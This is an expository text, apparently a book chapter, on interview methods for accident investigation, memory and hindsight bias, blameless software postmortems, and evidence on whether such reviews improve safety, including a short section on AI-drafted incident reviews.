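Psychologists have developed two interview methods that suit this work. In the critical decision method, a structured interview, the interviewer goes over one incident with the person several times to learn the cues, goals and options behind each decision. The cognitive interview uses techniques based on memory research to help witnesses remember more details correctly without leading them.

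### Where the critical decision method came from

During the Second World War, the American psychologist John Flanagan worked on improving flight training, bombing missions and combat leadership. According to *The Critical Incident Technique in Job Behavior Research*, he asked trainees and veterans to describe exactly what they had done, successfully and unsuccessfully, in a particular activity. He later formalised this as the critical incident technique. Asking a bombardier about one failed mission, rather than about what makes a good bombardier, yields fewer opinions and more events that someone else can check.

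Flanagan's technique collects accounts of what people did. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein wanted to know how people decide when they have only seconds to act. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco adapted the technique to interview 26 fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews and equipment at a fire (*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, 1988). The commanders had an average of 23 years' experience. *Critical Decision Method for Eliciting Knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) sets out the general method.

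### The four passes

Interviewers usually go through the incident four times. On the first pass, they choose it and listen to the whole story. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, looked for recent incidents, usually from the previous three months, in which someone with less experience might have failed. An accident investigator already has an incident and chooses only whom to interview. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's guide, *Critical Incident Technique*, recommends the main decision maker. Klein and his colleagues let each commander finish before asking questions. They thought the commanders cooperated more because this made the interviewer seem like a listener rather than an interrogator.

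On the second pass, the interviewer arranges the story into a timeline and the interviewee corrects it. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) gives a template for a shortened version of the method, with one timeline for the original account and another for the corrections. According to AHRQ, the timeline should include what the person thought and perceived as well as physical events such as alarms. An investigator can then compare this timeline with the one she has built from records.

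The third pass takes each decision point in turn, meaning each moment at which someone could have acted differently, whether or not the person thought of it then. These are the kinds of question an interviewer asks, with an invented version for the second officer on the Royal Majesty:

| Subject | General question | For the second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | What information did you have, and where did it come from? | What could you see and hear when the lookouts reported the red lights? |
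| Goals | What were you trying to achieve? | What were you mainly trying to do in that part of the watch? |
| Expectations | What did you think would happen next? | What did you expect to see over the following half hour? |
| Options | What else did you consider? | Did you think of doing anything about the lights? |

Interviewers also ask whether the situation reminded people of an earlier one. One fire commander had ordered a crowd to move back because he remembered a billboard that had crashed into the street after its supports burned away, a reason no one could have learned just by watching him.

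On the fourth pass, the interviewer asks "what if" questions that change a detail of the event. Klein and MacGregor list these questions as a type of probe rather than a separate pass. They found it especially useful to ask wildland fire commanders what might have happened if they had not taken some action. The answers showed what the commanders had been expecting, and so why they had acted.

Hypothetical questions need care after an accident. An interviewer who asks an anaesthetist "What if you had checked the bag?" tells her which cue mattered and invites her to admit a fault. Asking "What would you have done if the display had gone blank?" is more useful because it helps show how much she was relying on the display.

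### What it drew out of fire commanders

Klein and his colleagues examined 156 decision points. They found signs that the commander had compared two or more options in fewer than 12 per cent of them. In over 80 per cent, he had recognised the situation as typical and done what was typical for it. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

Sometimes a commander did consider several options, but one at a time, without comparing them. In one incident, a rescue team had to lift an unconscious woman from an overpass. The commander thought of the usual harness and saw that it would not work, then considered and rejected another standard piece of equipment. He then thought of a ladder belt, imagined the rescue with it, and went ahead.

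If experienced people usually decide this way under pressure, investigators should be wary of asking "Why did you do that instead of calling for help?" The interviewee may never have compared the two options, but may offer a comparison anyway to be cooperative. It is safer to ask what the situation looked like and what seemed to need doing.

The finding is more credible because the interviewers first tried to get an account of rules, calculation or deliberate choice, and turned to other kinds of description only when they could not. A bias from this approach would have produced too many comparisons rather than too few. However, the commanders might not remember a comparison that lasted two seconds. They also rarely saw themselves as choosing, and the researchers called their own division of incidents into decision points "largely inferential". Another team might have divided the same fires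 differently and got other percentages.

### What it drew out of nurses

Necrotizing enterocolitis is a bowel disease that mostly affects small or premature newborns. In the early 1990s it killed 20 to 40 per cent of the babies who developed it. Early detection is critical, but the early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system. For *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) interviewed 19 nurses from neonatal intensive care units in three hospitals. She asked for a case in which the nurse had rightly suspected the disease, then one in which the suspicion was wrong, and one in which the nurse had missed the early signs or thought the problem was something else.

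Nursing textbooks listed the common signs but often didn't separate early from late ones, and they concentrated on the abdomen. The nurses also watched the baby's colour, activity and breathing. When one sign was out of range, an experienced nurse would search the chart for another explanation.

Militello combined the nurses' strategies into a sequence. One or two early signs, such as a growing girth or hidden blood in the stool, make the nurse look for more. If two or more occur along with signs of infection, she will usually call a doctor or the charge nurse so they can stop the feeds and examine the baby. A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, means the baby needs immediate attention.

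Nurses regularly see all the early signs, and Militello writes that each is likely to appear at some point during a baby's stay. An investigator needs this kind of knowledge before deciding that a nurse "missed" something, because with only the textbook list, a swollen abdomen looks like a warning that anyone should have acted on.

However, her figures can't show how much any one sign should worry a nurse. She asked about false suspicions as well as correct ones, but she counted the signs by how concerned the nurse was, not by whether the baby turned out to be ill. Someone would still have to count how often the same signs appear in healthy babies.

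Militello was surprised to find few differences between 14 highly experienced nurses and 5 with less experience. The comparison was weak because the less experienced nurses had all worked in nursing for at least two years.

### How reliable the accounts are

To check the coding, two people independently classified 24 of the 117 stages into which Militello had divided the incidents. She reports their agreement as kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.81 for the cues, 0.82 for the nurse's level of concern, 0.74 for whether she suspected the disease, and only 0.50 for what she did, which an outsider might expect to be the easiest part to classify.

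High agreement means only that two readers found the same things in a transcript, not that the nurse would tell the same story in a second interview or that the story is true. A better test would be to interview people twice, some months apart, about incidents that a camera had recorded.

Klein and his colleagues had some grounds for trusting their commanders' memories. Earlier work on critical incidents had generally found that people report unusual events more accurately and fully than routine ones, and the commanders gave vivid accounts even of fires from 5 to 10 years before. But vivid memories can be wrong. Neisser and Harsch (1992), in *Phantom Flashbulbs*, asked students the morning after the space shuttle Challenger exploded how they had heard the news, and asked them again about two and a half years later. Of the 44 who answered both times, 11 got every main point wrong the second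 time, yet many were confident.

Klein and MacGregor say that people remember their critical incidents well partly because they have thought about and discussed them since. For an accident investigator, that is also a reason for caution, because people may pick up someone else's version each time they discuss the incident.

### The cognitive interview

Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman, two American psychologists, developed the cognitive interview in the 1980s for police work with witnesses. It has four main techniques:

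- **Restoring the context.** The witness pictures the scene before describing it, including the sounds, the weather and her own mood. This draws on the principle of encoding specificity, from Tulving and Thomson (1973), according to which a reminder works best when it overlaps with what the person took in at the time.
- **Reporting everything.** The witness mentions even details that seem trivial or incomplete. One fragment may bring back another, and witnesses are poor judges of what an investigator will find useful.
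- **Changing the order.** She tells the story again from the end or from its most memorable moment. People who recount events forwards tend to fill gaps with what normally happens, and starting elsewhere makes that harder.
- **Changing the perspective.** She describes what someone else at the scene would have seen. The idea is that a memory has several routes to it, so one reminder may succeed where another has failed.

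In later versions, the interviewer also builds rapport, asks open questions, doesn't interrupt, and tells the witness to say "I don't know" rather than guess.

Asking a witness to describe events from another person's perspective is the riskiest of the four techniques, because the witness may start imagining what that person saw. An operator asked to describe the control room from his supervisor's chair might add an alarm light that he never noticed from his own. An investigator can skip this technique and still use the other three.

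Geiselman, Fisher, MacKinnon and Holland (1985) tested an early version of the cognitive interview on students who had watched police training films of violent crimes. About two days later, experienced law-enforcement interviewers questioned them. The students recalled an average of 41 correct details in cognitive interviews and 29 in standard ones. They also gave an average of 7.3 incorrect details in cognitive interviews and 6.1 in standard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Klein and his colleagues cite this work as support for taking their commanders through an incident more than once.

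The pattern has held up in two meta-analyses. Köhnken, Milne and colleagues (1999), in *The cognitive interview*, combined 55 comparisons and found an average effect of 0.87 for correct details and 0.28 for incorrect ones, on the same scale that Guilbault and colleagues used for hindsight bias. At those sizes, a witness in a cognitive interview will give more correct details than one in an ordinary interview about 73 times in 100, and more incorrect details about 58 times in 100. Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010) found effects of 1.20 for correct details and 0.24 for incorrect ones.

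In the 1999 analysis, 85 per cent of the details from cognitive interviews were correct, compared with 82 per cent from the others. The method therefore gives an investigator a fuller account of about the same accuracy. At 85 per cent, a witness who reports 60 details gets about nine wrong, and her manner may not show which ones.

Most of these experiments used students who had watched a short film, rather than people whose colleagues had just been hurt. Fisher, Geiselman and Amador (1989) ran a field test with Miami detectives who were interviewing real victims and witnesses. After training, seven detectives obtained 47 per cent more information than they had before, and 63 per cent more than colleagues without the training. The researchers could not be certain which details were true, but more than nine-tenths of those they could compare with other witnesses' statements matched.

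A full cognitive interview takes time, which police officers often say they lack. In *The efficacy of mnemonic components of the cognitive interview*, Davis, McMahon and Greenwood (2005) stopped asking witnesses to recall events in a different order and from another perspective, and gave them further attempts at free recall instead. This shortened the interviews with little loss of benefit. Dando, Wilcock and Milne (2009) tested another shortcut for front-line officers, in which witnesses brought the context back to mind by sketching the scene and talking about it as they drew. This worked about as well as the longer spoken instructions. Both studies used mock witnesses, so there is less evidence that the short versions work after real incidents than there is for the full method.

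A sketch is easy to add to an accident interview. Klein and MacGregor arrived at this practice independently and almost always let interviewees draw a map and describe events on it.

### Choosing between them

The cognitive interview is better for recovering what someone perceived, and the critical decision method is better for finding out how they judged it. If a signaller can't remember which lamps were lit, the investigator should help her picture the scene again and let her talk. If she remembers a flashing lamp but the investigator doesn't understand why she ignored it, questions about her goals and expectations will help more.

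Most accident interviews need both a cognitive interview and questions about decision points. The cognitive interview should come first, because questions about decision points are more specific and so more likely to reveal information to the witness. An interviewer who begins with "What did you make of the flashing lamp?" can no longer find out whether the signaller would have mentioned the lamp unprompted.

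Almost all the evidence for the critical decision method comes from studies of expertise done to improve training or equipment design. The commanders were describing fires they had usually handled well to researchers with no power over their careers, and Militello promised the nurses confidentiality. A pilot who may lose her licence has reasons to withhold information, and the interviewer's probes don't remove those reasons.

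### Replacing a leading question

The following exchange is invented. An investigator is interviewing an operator at a chemical plant where a tank has overflowed.

The interviewer begins, "Didn't you notice the high-level alarm?" The operator looks down and says he supposes he must have heard it. She asks him to forget that question and starts again. "Take me back to just after four o'clock. Where were you, and what was going on?" He says he was at the panel, on the phone to a tanker driver who wanted to leave. "A yellow alarm came up, and I silenced it." She asks, "What did you take it to mean?" He answers, "That the transfer pump had started. You get one every time."

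In her opening question, she named the cue that mattered, assumed that he could have recognised it as a high-level alarm, and implied that he should have acted. His reply is nearly useless as evidence, because it may be a memory, a guess or an apology. When she asked the later questions, he mentioned the phone call and the colour of the alarm, and made a claim that investigators can check against the plant's log.

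A single word in a question can change a witness's answer. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed students films of car crashes. Students who were asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other gave an average of 40.8 miles an hour, compared with 34.0 when the verb was "hit". In a second experiment, students returned a week later to say whether they had seen broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 of the 50 who had read "smashed" said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had read "hit".

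### The interviewee knows the outcome too

Witnesses are prone to hindsight bias too, and can misremember what they thought at the time, as Fischhoff's forecasters did after President Nixon's trips. In the infusion case, the team pressed the device's off button although it did not appear to be running. After the empty bag turned up, one of them could sincerely have believed that they had suspected the device all along.

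People can also remember an event as less foreseeable than it was. Mark and Mellor (1991) found that workers who lost their jobs in a round of layoffs were less likely to say they had seen it coming than colleagues who kept theirs. Someone who might share the blame for an accident has a similar reason to remember it as unforeseeable. Interviewers therefore can't correct every account as if the witness had exaggerated how foreseeable the accident was.

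Asking people for their reasons raises a deeper difficulty, because they may never have known why they acted. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The share choosing each pair rose from left to right (12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent), so position seems to have had a strong effect. No shopper mentioned position when giving a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour as an observer would, by looking for a plausible cause.

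Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In some trials the researchers secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead. People detected at most about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they readily explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

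These findings are a serious problem for anyone looking for a second story. The investigator asks why an action made sense at the time, and an intelligent person who wants to help will usually find an answer. If the answer is invented, the second story has no better basis than the verdict of carelessness it replaces, and it may be harder to doubt because it comes from someone who was there.

The objection does not apply to everything a witness says. A fire commander with 23 years of experience has a real basis for his decisions, which the shoppers lacked, although Klein and MacGregor admit that the cues behind his quickest decisions are particularly hard to obtain. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can report fairly well what they were attending to, especially soon afterwards, and go wrong mainly when asked to explain the causes. So "I was on the phone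 and saw a yellow light" is likely to be more reliable than "I silenced it because I was tired", which includes the witness's theory about the cause.

Klein and his colleagues, who knew of Nisbett and Wilson's paper, treated introspection as indirect evidence and a good source of hypotheses. That standard seems right for accident investigation too. The chemical plant operator says he thought the alarm was the one that sounds when the pump starts. His explanation fails if the log shows no such alarm on earlier transfers. An alarm on every earlier transfer would make it at least plausible, though he may still have thought of it only afterwards.

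### Protecting the account

Investigators can reduce the damage by interviewing early. *Interviewing Tips for RCA2 Reviews*, a guide for hospital reviews, uses Dekker's question of why the action made sense at the time. It recommends interviewing people, preferably in person, as soon as the review team has identified its questions. But people can describe what happened in their own words before the questions are ready, so a team that expects to spend a week drafting them should at least collect written accounts on the first day.

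It is also worthwhile to interview witnesses separately, before they have talked to each other. In *Memory Conformity*, Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) showed pairs of people films of the same event from different angles, so that each saw things the other could not. Of those who then discussed it, 71 per cent later reported at least one detail they could only have got from their partner. Accounts given in the group debriefs common in software operations are not independent, which matters most when an investigator wants to count two matching accounts as two pieces of evidence.

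Playing back recordings can restore the context better than imagination does, but it can also add details to a person's memory that they never noticed at the time. If an investigator had begun by showing the Royal Majesty's officers a photograph of the GPS display with its small letters, the officers might later have remembered reading those letters. The investigator should take the free account first, then play the recording in short stretches, stopping before the outcome to ask what the person was expecting.

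The interviewer should also keep the outcome out of her questions. Wells and Bradfield (1998) had people watch a security video and pick the culprit from a set of photographs that did not include him, so every choice was wrong. The researchers then told some of them that they had identified the suspect. Compared with the rest, those people later remembered being more certain when they chose, having a better view and paying closer attention. An operator who learns from the investigator that the alarm was genuine may likewise remember hearing it more clearly than he did.

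Most interviewees already know the outcome, so an interviewer who doesn't mention it only avoids adding to their hindsight bias. But a few may not know yet. If a nurse went home at seven and the patient collapsed at nine, an investigator who interviews her before she hears about the collapse can get an account of the evening without hindsight.

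## Blameless postmortems in software operations

A few days after a website goes down, the engineers who repaired it often meet to work out what happened. Many software companies call the resulting written review a blameless postmortem. The reviewers assume good intentions and do not punish the people involved. These reviews borrow heavily from accident investigation, but colleagues run them for each other, and the meeting usually lasts about an hour.

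### How the ideas reached software

Cook wrote *How Complex Systems Fail* with patient safety in mind. Web engineers came across it in *Web Operations* (2010), a collection from the technical publisher O'Reilly. An engineer at HubSpot, a marketing software company, was still recommending it after two years of running reviews.

John Allspaw, one of that book's editors, worked at the online marketplace Etsy. In 2012 he described Etsy's postmortems in a post that he later republished on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. He took the comparison of first and second stories from *Behind Human Error*. He also used Dekker's criticism of the "Bad Apple Theory", which blames failures on a few unreliable people. Earlier that year, in *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient*, he had complained that engineers look for the one place where "a human touched something" and call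 it the root cause.

In site reliability engineering, a practice that began at Google, software engineers are responsible for keeping large computer services running. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in its 2016 book on the subject, spread the blameless review well beyond Etsy. Etsy acknowledged the same year that Allspaw's post had lacked practical advice, which Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg (2016) supplied in *Debriefing Facilitation Guide*. They describe many of their techniques as a translation of Klein's critical decision method.

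In March 2017, about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange company IEX and Ohio State University met in New York to compare failures. They named their report *Winter storm STELLA* after a snowstorm that stranded many of them for an extra night. The report is the most candid of these sources about how reviews go wrong.

Google and Etsy disagree about the purpose of a review. Google wants a record of the incident, an understanding of its causes and actions to make a repeat less likely. At Etsy, Allspaw and colleagues tell facilitators that they "are not looking for causes" and that a good review may produce no fixes at all. They count a meeting as successful if at least one person learned something that will change their work and at least half of those present would attend another. These criteria do not measure whether the same outages recur.

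### From outage to published review

Google advises teams to decide in advance which events need a review. Its examples include downtime beyond a set limit, any data loss, a fault that monitoring missed, and any event in which the on-call engineer had to step in. Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* instead uses surprise at an outcome as the trigger. This trigger can include near misses that harmed nobody, but only if someone admits to having been surprised. A downtime limit is harder to evade, though it selects events by how badly they turned out.

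At Etsy, the people closest to the event draft the first timeline. Someone who was not involved then leads the postmortem meeting, ideally with a second facilitator and a separate note-taker. Google prefers a single owner for each postmortem document, with several collaborators, and asks senior engineers to review the draft.

To build a timeline, the engineers writing a postmortem gather logs, graphs, the times of people's actions and the chat messages sent during the outage. The chat is especially valuable because it shows what people believed before they knew the outcome. The Royal Majesty investigators had no comparable record of what the officers believed. The chat record is still incomplete, because engineers in the same room also talk to each other, and usually nobody records those conversations.

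Before a postmortem meeting, the facilitator talks privately to the people whom others might blame. She opens the meeting by explaining that the group is there to reconstruct events, then leads them through the timeline. Allspaw and colleagues allot 35 to 40 minutes of an hour-long meeting to the timeline. Anyone who thinks of a fix writes it down for later, since the full sequence often shows that the first ideas were irrelevant.

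As in any group debrief, the accounts people give in the meeting are not independent. In *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014), Allspaw recommended asking people for their stories before showing them any data to "refresh" their memory. The natural time to ask is in the private conversations before the meeting.

**The questions.** Etsy's facilitators ask "how" instead of "why", because they find that "why" invites people to defend themselves or supply a tidy cause. PagerDuty's *Analysis Questions*, from a company that sells alerting software, gives similar advice. Some typical replacements are:

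| What someone says or wants to ask | What the facilitator asks |
|---|---|
| "It was broken." | How could you tell? |
| "So I decided to page the person on call." | Have you ever not done that in similar circumstances? |
| "Obviously I didn't want to do it that way." | Is that obvious to everyone here? |
| "Why didn't the canary catch this?" | How good is the canary at catching this kind of problem? |

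The last pair comes from a Microsoft training course. A canary is a trial release to a small share of users or machines. The replacement question is better because it is about how often the check works on ordinary days, which nobody can learn from the outage alone.

The advice to ask "how" instead of "why" is useful when it leads investigators to ask for a description of what the person saw and expected. Changing the word is not enough to remove blame, since "How could you miss it?" is still an accusation. "Why did that make sense to you?" is close to the question Dekker wants investigators to ask, even though it begins with "why".

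Etsy leaves decisions about fixes to a small group that meets about two working days later. One company at the STELLA meeting waited about ten days. Google requires every follow-up action to have an owner, a priority, a tracking number and a verifiable end state.

Google circulates postmortems as widely as it can within the company, through a shared collection, a newsletter and reading clubs. New engineers act out old incidents in an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune. Public reports tend to be less detailed, and the STELLA participants called them "pale and stale" compared with what insiders knew.

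Some public reports describe how an incident looked to the staff handling it. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, published a detailed report on its outage of 18 November 2025 the same day. A faulty file had made its software crash. For a while the system alternated between producing good and bad versions of the file, so the network kept recovering and failing again. By coincidence, the company's status page, which ran on separate equipment, also went down. The report explains that the repeated failures and the status page outage led staff to suspect an attack. A reader who knew only the cause would probably wonder why they had spent time on that idea.

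### A worked outage

Google's later workbook gives another account in a chapter also titled *Postmortem Culture*. Google keeps some servers in racks at other companies' data centres and calls these racks satellites. To retire one, an automated process listed the active machines in the rack, selected the satellite machines that matched the list, and erased their disks.

Once, the erasure succeeded but a later step failed. Engineers ran the process again to find the fault. By then the rack had no active machines, so the list was empty. The software treated an empty list as "no filter", selected every satellite machine in the world, and erased all their disks within minutes. Users' connections went to Google's own data centres instead, and the service was slightly slower during the two days it took to reinstall the machines.

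This is a good second story as an account of the software. Retrying a failed job is a normal way to debug it, and the same steps that had been harmless the first time were destructive the second. The explanation would apply to any engineer who had retried the job. Google's remedies fit this explanation and included preventing any single operation from affecting servers of different classes and adding an alert for when too large a share of the machines disappears.

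For contrast, the workbook includes a deliberately bad report on the same outage. It is a first story that blames one engineer alone, mentions "careless ignorance" and proposes to make humans "less error-prone".

The better account still relies on "should have", though less obviously. It attributes the outage partly to "insufficient rate limits", meaning limits on how many machines the process could handle at once. This implies that someone should have set stricter limits, without naming anyone. People judged the limits insufficient only after the disks were gone. A second story would explain what the limits were for and whether stricter ones would have delayed ordinary maintenance.

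The account also calls the treatment of the empty list a bug. That treatment was certainly dangerous here, but it is common elsewhere. A shopper who ticks no boxes on a shoe website expects to see all the shoes, and whoever designed the software may have had that kind of search in mind. The account doesn't explain what the engineers saw before the second run. If the screen showed how many machines the process had selected, the investigator would need to ask how the engineers read the number. If it didn't, displaying the number would be an easy improvement.

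Three years later a similar incident took many satellites out of service. Google says the earlier fixes greatly reduced the extent of this incident, but gives no figures. If so, the most valuable fixes were probably the ones that limited the damage from any mistaken command, since correcting the empty list would have helped only with that one fault.

### Why companies leave out punishment

Allspaw argues that an engineer who expects a reprimand has a reason to leave out details. Managers then know less about how people really work, hidden faults stay in place, and another engineer eventually runs into them. He wants engineers to be able to describe without fear what they did, saw, expected and assumed.

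The argument is stronger for some details than for others. Computers log most of the commands engineers type, so a frightened engineer can't easily hide those. But she can keep quiet about having been unsure, having skipped a check that everyone skips, or having nearly caused the same outage a month before, all of which a second story needs. *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* describes the behaviour Etsy hoped for, in which staff told the whole company about their errors so that others would not repeat them.

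Google describes an engineer whose release took down a critical service for four minutes. He reversed the change at once and received two bonuses from colleagues and a round of applause at a company meeting. This was an easy case because the outage was short and he handled it well. The STELLA participants reported that blame and penalties increase with the severity of the outcome. An engineer deciding how much to admit will care more about how people were treated after the worst outage than about the applause in this case.

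The best evidence that fear suppresses information comes from outside software. In 1996 the Harvard organisational researcher Amy Edmondson reported on drug errors in hospital nursing units. She had expected better-run units to record fewer errors, but they recorded more, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. Her *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) examined 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that teams whose members felt safe admitting mistakes and asking for help did more to learn from their work. Both studies were correlational, so good learning may also have made people feel safer. They imply that a company's count of reported incidents may rise after it stops punishing people for mistakes.

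Collections of public incident reports are less helpful. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi et al., 2016) draws on 1,247 news stories and public reports about 597 outages at 32 internet services. More than half of the outages had no stated cause. Such collections can show which kinds of fault are common, but they can't show whether engineers at companies with blameless reviews disclosed more, because readers see only what each company chose to publish. Google writes that its reviews have led to fewer outages, but it offers no comparison.

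### Objections from practice

The "five whys", a method from Toyota's factories, has attracted the most detailed criticism. The investigator asks why something happened, then why that happened, and so on until the fifth answer gives the root cause. HubSpot modelled its reviews on a version by the entrepreneur Eric Ries.

Allspaw criticizes a textbook example about a failed server. The server failed because an engineer used an obscure part of it wrongly. He did not know how to use it because he had not been trained, and he had not been trained because his manager did not believe in training new engineers. With each answer, the group passes over other questions, such as how the engineer had tested his work and why he thought it was right. After five steps, the group has moved the blame from the engineer to his manager and learned almost nothing about the server.

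Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, makes the same case for hospitals. In the paper's example, a nurse gives a drug to the wrong patient because nobody checked the wristband. The wristband was missing because the printer had jammed, and the printer had jammed because of its design. Another team could start with two patients with similar names sharing a room, and trace that to a shortage of nurses, an outbreak of norovirus and a culture of "just get the job done". Both chains of causes are correct, but Card's full diagram of the incident has more than 75 causes and contributing factors, and a single chain would identify only one of them for action, or two at best, which is under 3 per cent.

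The percentage slightly overstates the point, because some causes matter more than others. Card himself observes that a barcode reader that blocks the drug until the nurse scans the right wristband would do more to prevent a repeat than a better printer. But this also counts against the five whys, because the best place to intervene was near the beginning of the chain and the method leads to the end.

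In reply, *Incident management for high-velocity teams*, published by Atlassian, which sells software for this work, argues that a whole team should answer the questions and that the answers can include process and culture. This would improve the answers, but they would still form a single chain. A team that follows every plausible answer at each step is drawing a diagram like Card's.

A related problem is that filling in a template's boxes for impact, root cause and actions can produce a complete document with nothing surprising in it. The STELLA participants found that reviews concentrated on code and rarely considered staffing, deadlines or management. After expensive outages, some meetings were little more than "staged events". Templates do have uses, such as reminding authors to state how many users an outage affected. But thorough reviews need trained facilitators. Etsy gave its facilitators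 three seminars, a workshop and practice alongside experienced colleagues. In Code for America's *From Accident to Investment*, a practitioner admits that his reviews stopped improving when he stopped putting in that effort. A one-hour meeting of 50 people also takes 50 hours of work, excluding the writing, so most companies have time for thorough reviews of only a few incidents.

Polite wording can also hide blame. Google's workbook gives an example in which Sandy missed a training session and an outage lasted longer as a result. A colleague asks Sandy's manager why he doesn't make sure everyone finishes the training. In Google's improved version, the colleague observes that "the on-caller" missed training that would have let them fix the outage faster, and suggests making it compulsory. This version is kinder, and the colleague sensibly adds that people forget training under pressure. But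 it still attributes the longer outage to something Sandy failed to do, and everyone at the meeting knows who was on call. Nobody asks why Sandy missed the session, or why the command was so hard to use without it.

Doubts like these led J. Paul Reed, a consultant on software operations, to prefer the term "blame-aware". He argued that people blame by instinct, and that a group does better to notice this than to claim it has stopped. The STELLA participants instead distinguished blame, which attributes an outcome to a source, as when rain ruins a picnic, from a sanction, which is a penalty for a person. In these terms, many reviews that companies call blameless are only "sanctionless". "Blame-aware" seems the more accurate description of how people behave in a review. However, an engineer deciding whether to speak mostly needs to know whether she will be punished. The term "sanctionless"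 addresses that directly, provided that managers keep the promise. Whether they should ever make exceptions is a question about just culture.

A good review may lead to nothing if nobody carries out its actions. Google warns that teams often forget actions that aren't formally tracked, and it rewards engineers for finishing them as well as for writing the review. This is sound advice for fixes that are worth making, but some aren't. Cook argues in his essay that remedies added after accidents usually make a system more complicated and so create new ways for it to fail.

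In one of the STELLA cases, a tool used partly for incident reviews made an incident harder to resolve. A company had installed a program that recorded every command its operators typed, both for auditors and to provide timelines for reviews. When a separate logging system became blocked, the program could not write its entries, and each command hung until it timed out. Simple commands took minutes while the team was trying to find out why a group of servers was so slow to start. Because such additions can cause problems, a team may have good reason to drop a proposed action, and it should record that reason so that others can tell a decision from an oversight.

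### Reviews drafted by AI tools

Since about 2024, companies that sell incident-management software, including PagerDuty, Datadog and incident.io, have offered tools that draft a review from an outage's chat messages, alerts and other records. The tools can take over the slow work of collecting times from several chat channels, and engineers can check the result against the originals. They may also help with old reviews, which so few people read that one STELLA participant called his company's collection "write-only memory".

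No published trial seems to have compared AI-drafted postmortems with human-written ones, so nobody can give a reliable error rate. *OpenRCA* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the related task of finding the causes of 335 software failures from logs and other measurements. The best system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved about 11 per cent. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure should not be applied to current tools. Drafting a postmortem is also easier when engineers have already found the cause and discussed it in the chat.

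Zalando, an online fashion retailer, used language models to look for patterns in two years of its own postmortems. In *Dead Ends or Data Goldmines?* (2025), its engineers reported that the models sometimes invented details and sometimes attributed an outage to a technology that had not caused it, because the postmortem mentioned the technology prominently. Zalando kept people checking the results.

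Inventions are fairly easy to catch because someone who was there will usually object, but a plausible account of what people overlooked is harder to challenge. In another STELLA case, a service for building and testing software stalled because a message server was failing. The team's console showed the server as healthy, and the company that hosted it told them the problem was elsewhere. If the company had said this by telephone, a model working from the logs would have had the server's errors but not the reason for discounting them, and could easily have written that the team overlooked a failing server.

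The engineers might then accept the draft, since they know how the incident ended and the sentence fits that outcome. To guard against this, the facilitator should collect people's own accounts before showing them the draft. She should also delete any sentence about what someone noticed, believed or missed unless a chat message or an interview supports it.

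## Whether investigating this way makes systems safer

Software companies offer little evidence on whether their reviews prevent outages. Hospitals provide more, because researchers have read and graded hundreds of their investigation reports.

Advocates of second stories claim that their investigations find different causes, that these findings lead to stronger recommendations, and that the recommendations reduce accidents. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, investigators might learn why a nurse misread a pump but recommend only a reminder to staff, or they might recommend a better pump that the hospital never buys.

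### Different causes

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight investigation manuals and found that each contained a model of how accidents happen, usually one in which several failures and background conditions combine. They argued that investigators who follow a manual find the kinds of cause its model includes. Assumptions also vary between industries. Reiman and Rollenhagen (2011), in *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety*, describe a Swedish study in which rail investigators tended to see individual error as the cause of events, while investigators in some other industries paid more attention to the conditions people worked in. But rail accidents may differ from other accidents, so a fair comparison requires applying different methods to the same accident.

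Underwood and Waterson (2014) compared three methods by using each to analyse the 2007 Grayrigg train derailment in England. Two were systems methods and the third was based on James Reason's work. All three took in the wider system, and they differed mainly in how they presented the findings. However, the same researchers applied all three to an accident that others had already investigated, so the choice of method could not affect what evidence anyone collected. A better test would randomly assign methods to separate teams, with several teams for each method because investigators using the same one may also differ. Johnson, Oltedal and Holloway studied this problem in *Comparing the identification of recommendations by different accident investigators*.

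England's National Health Service (NHS) introduced the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) in August 2022 and made it mandatory for all NHS trusts from autumn 2023 (Couto and Welch, 2026, *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On*). Under the previous framework, trusts mostly used root cause analysis, which works back from an incident to its underlying causes. Under PSIRF, investigators are meant to look at how people, tasks, equipment, the organisation and its surroundings affected each other.

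Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (*From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, 2026) compared seven reports from each period at one mental health trust, scoring them from 0 to 2 on several qualities. The average score for using a systems approach rose from 1.14 to 2.00. Average scores also rose for considering local rationality (1.42 to 1.86) and avoiding counterfactual reasoning (1.00 to 1.57), but with so few reports, both of these increases could be due to chance.

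The scoring tool was also designed for the new kind of report, so it favoured the later ones. The incidents differed too, since the later reports all concerned homicides or non-accidental deaths, while the earlier ones included a medication error and a case of physical deterioration.

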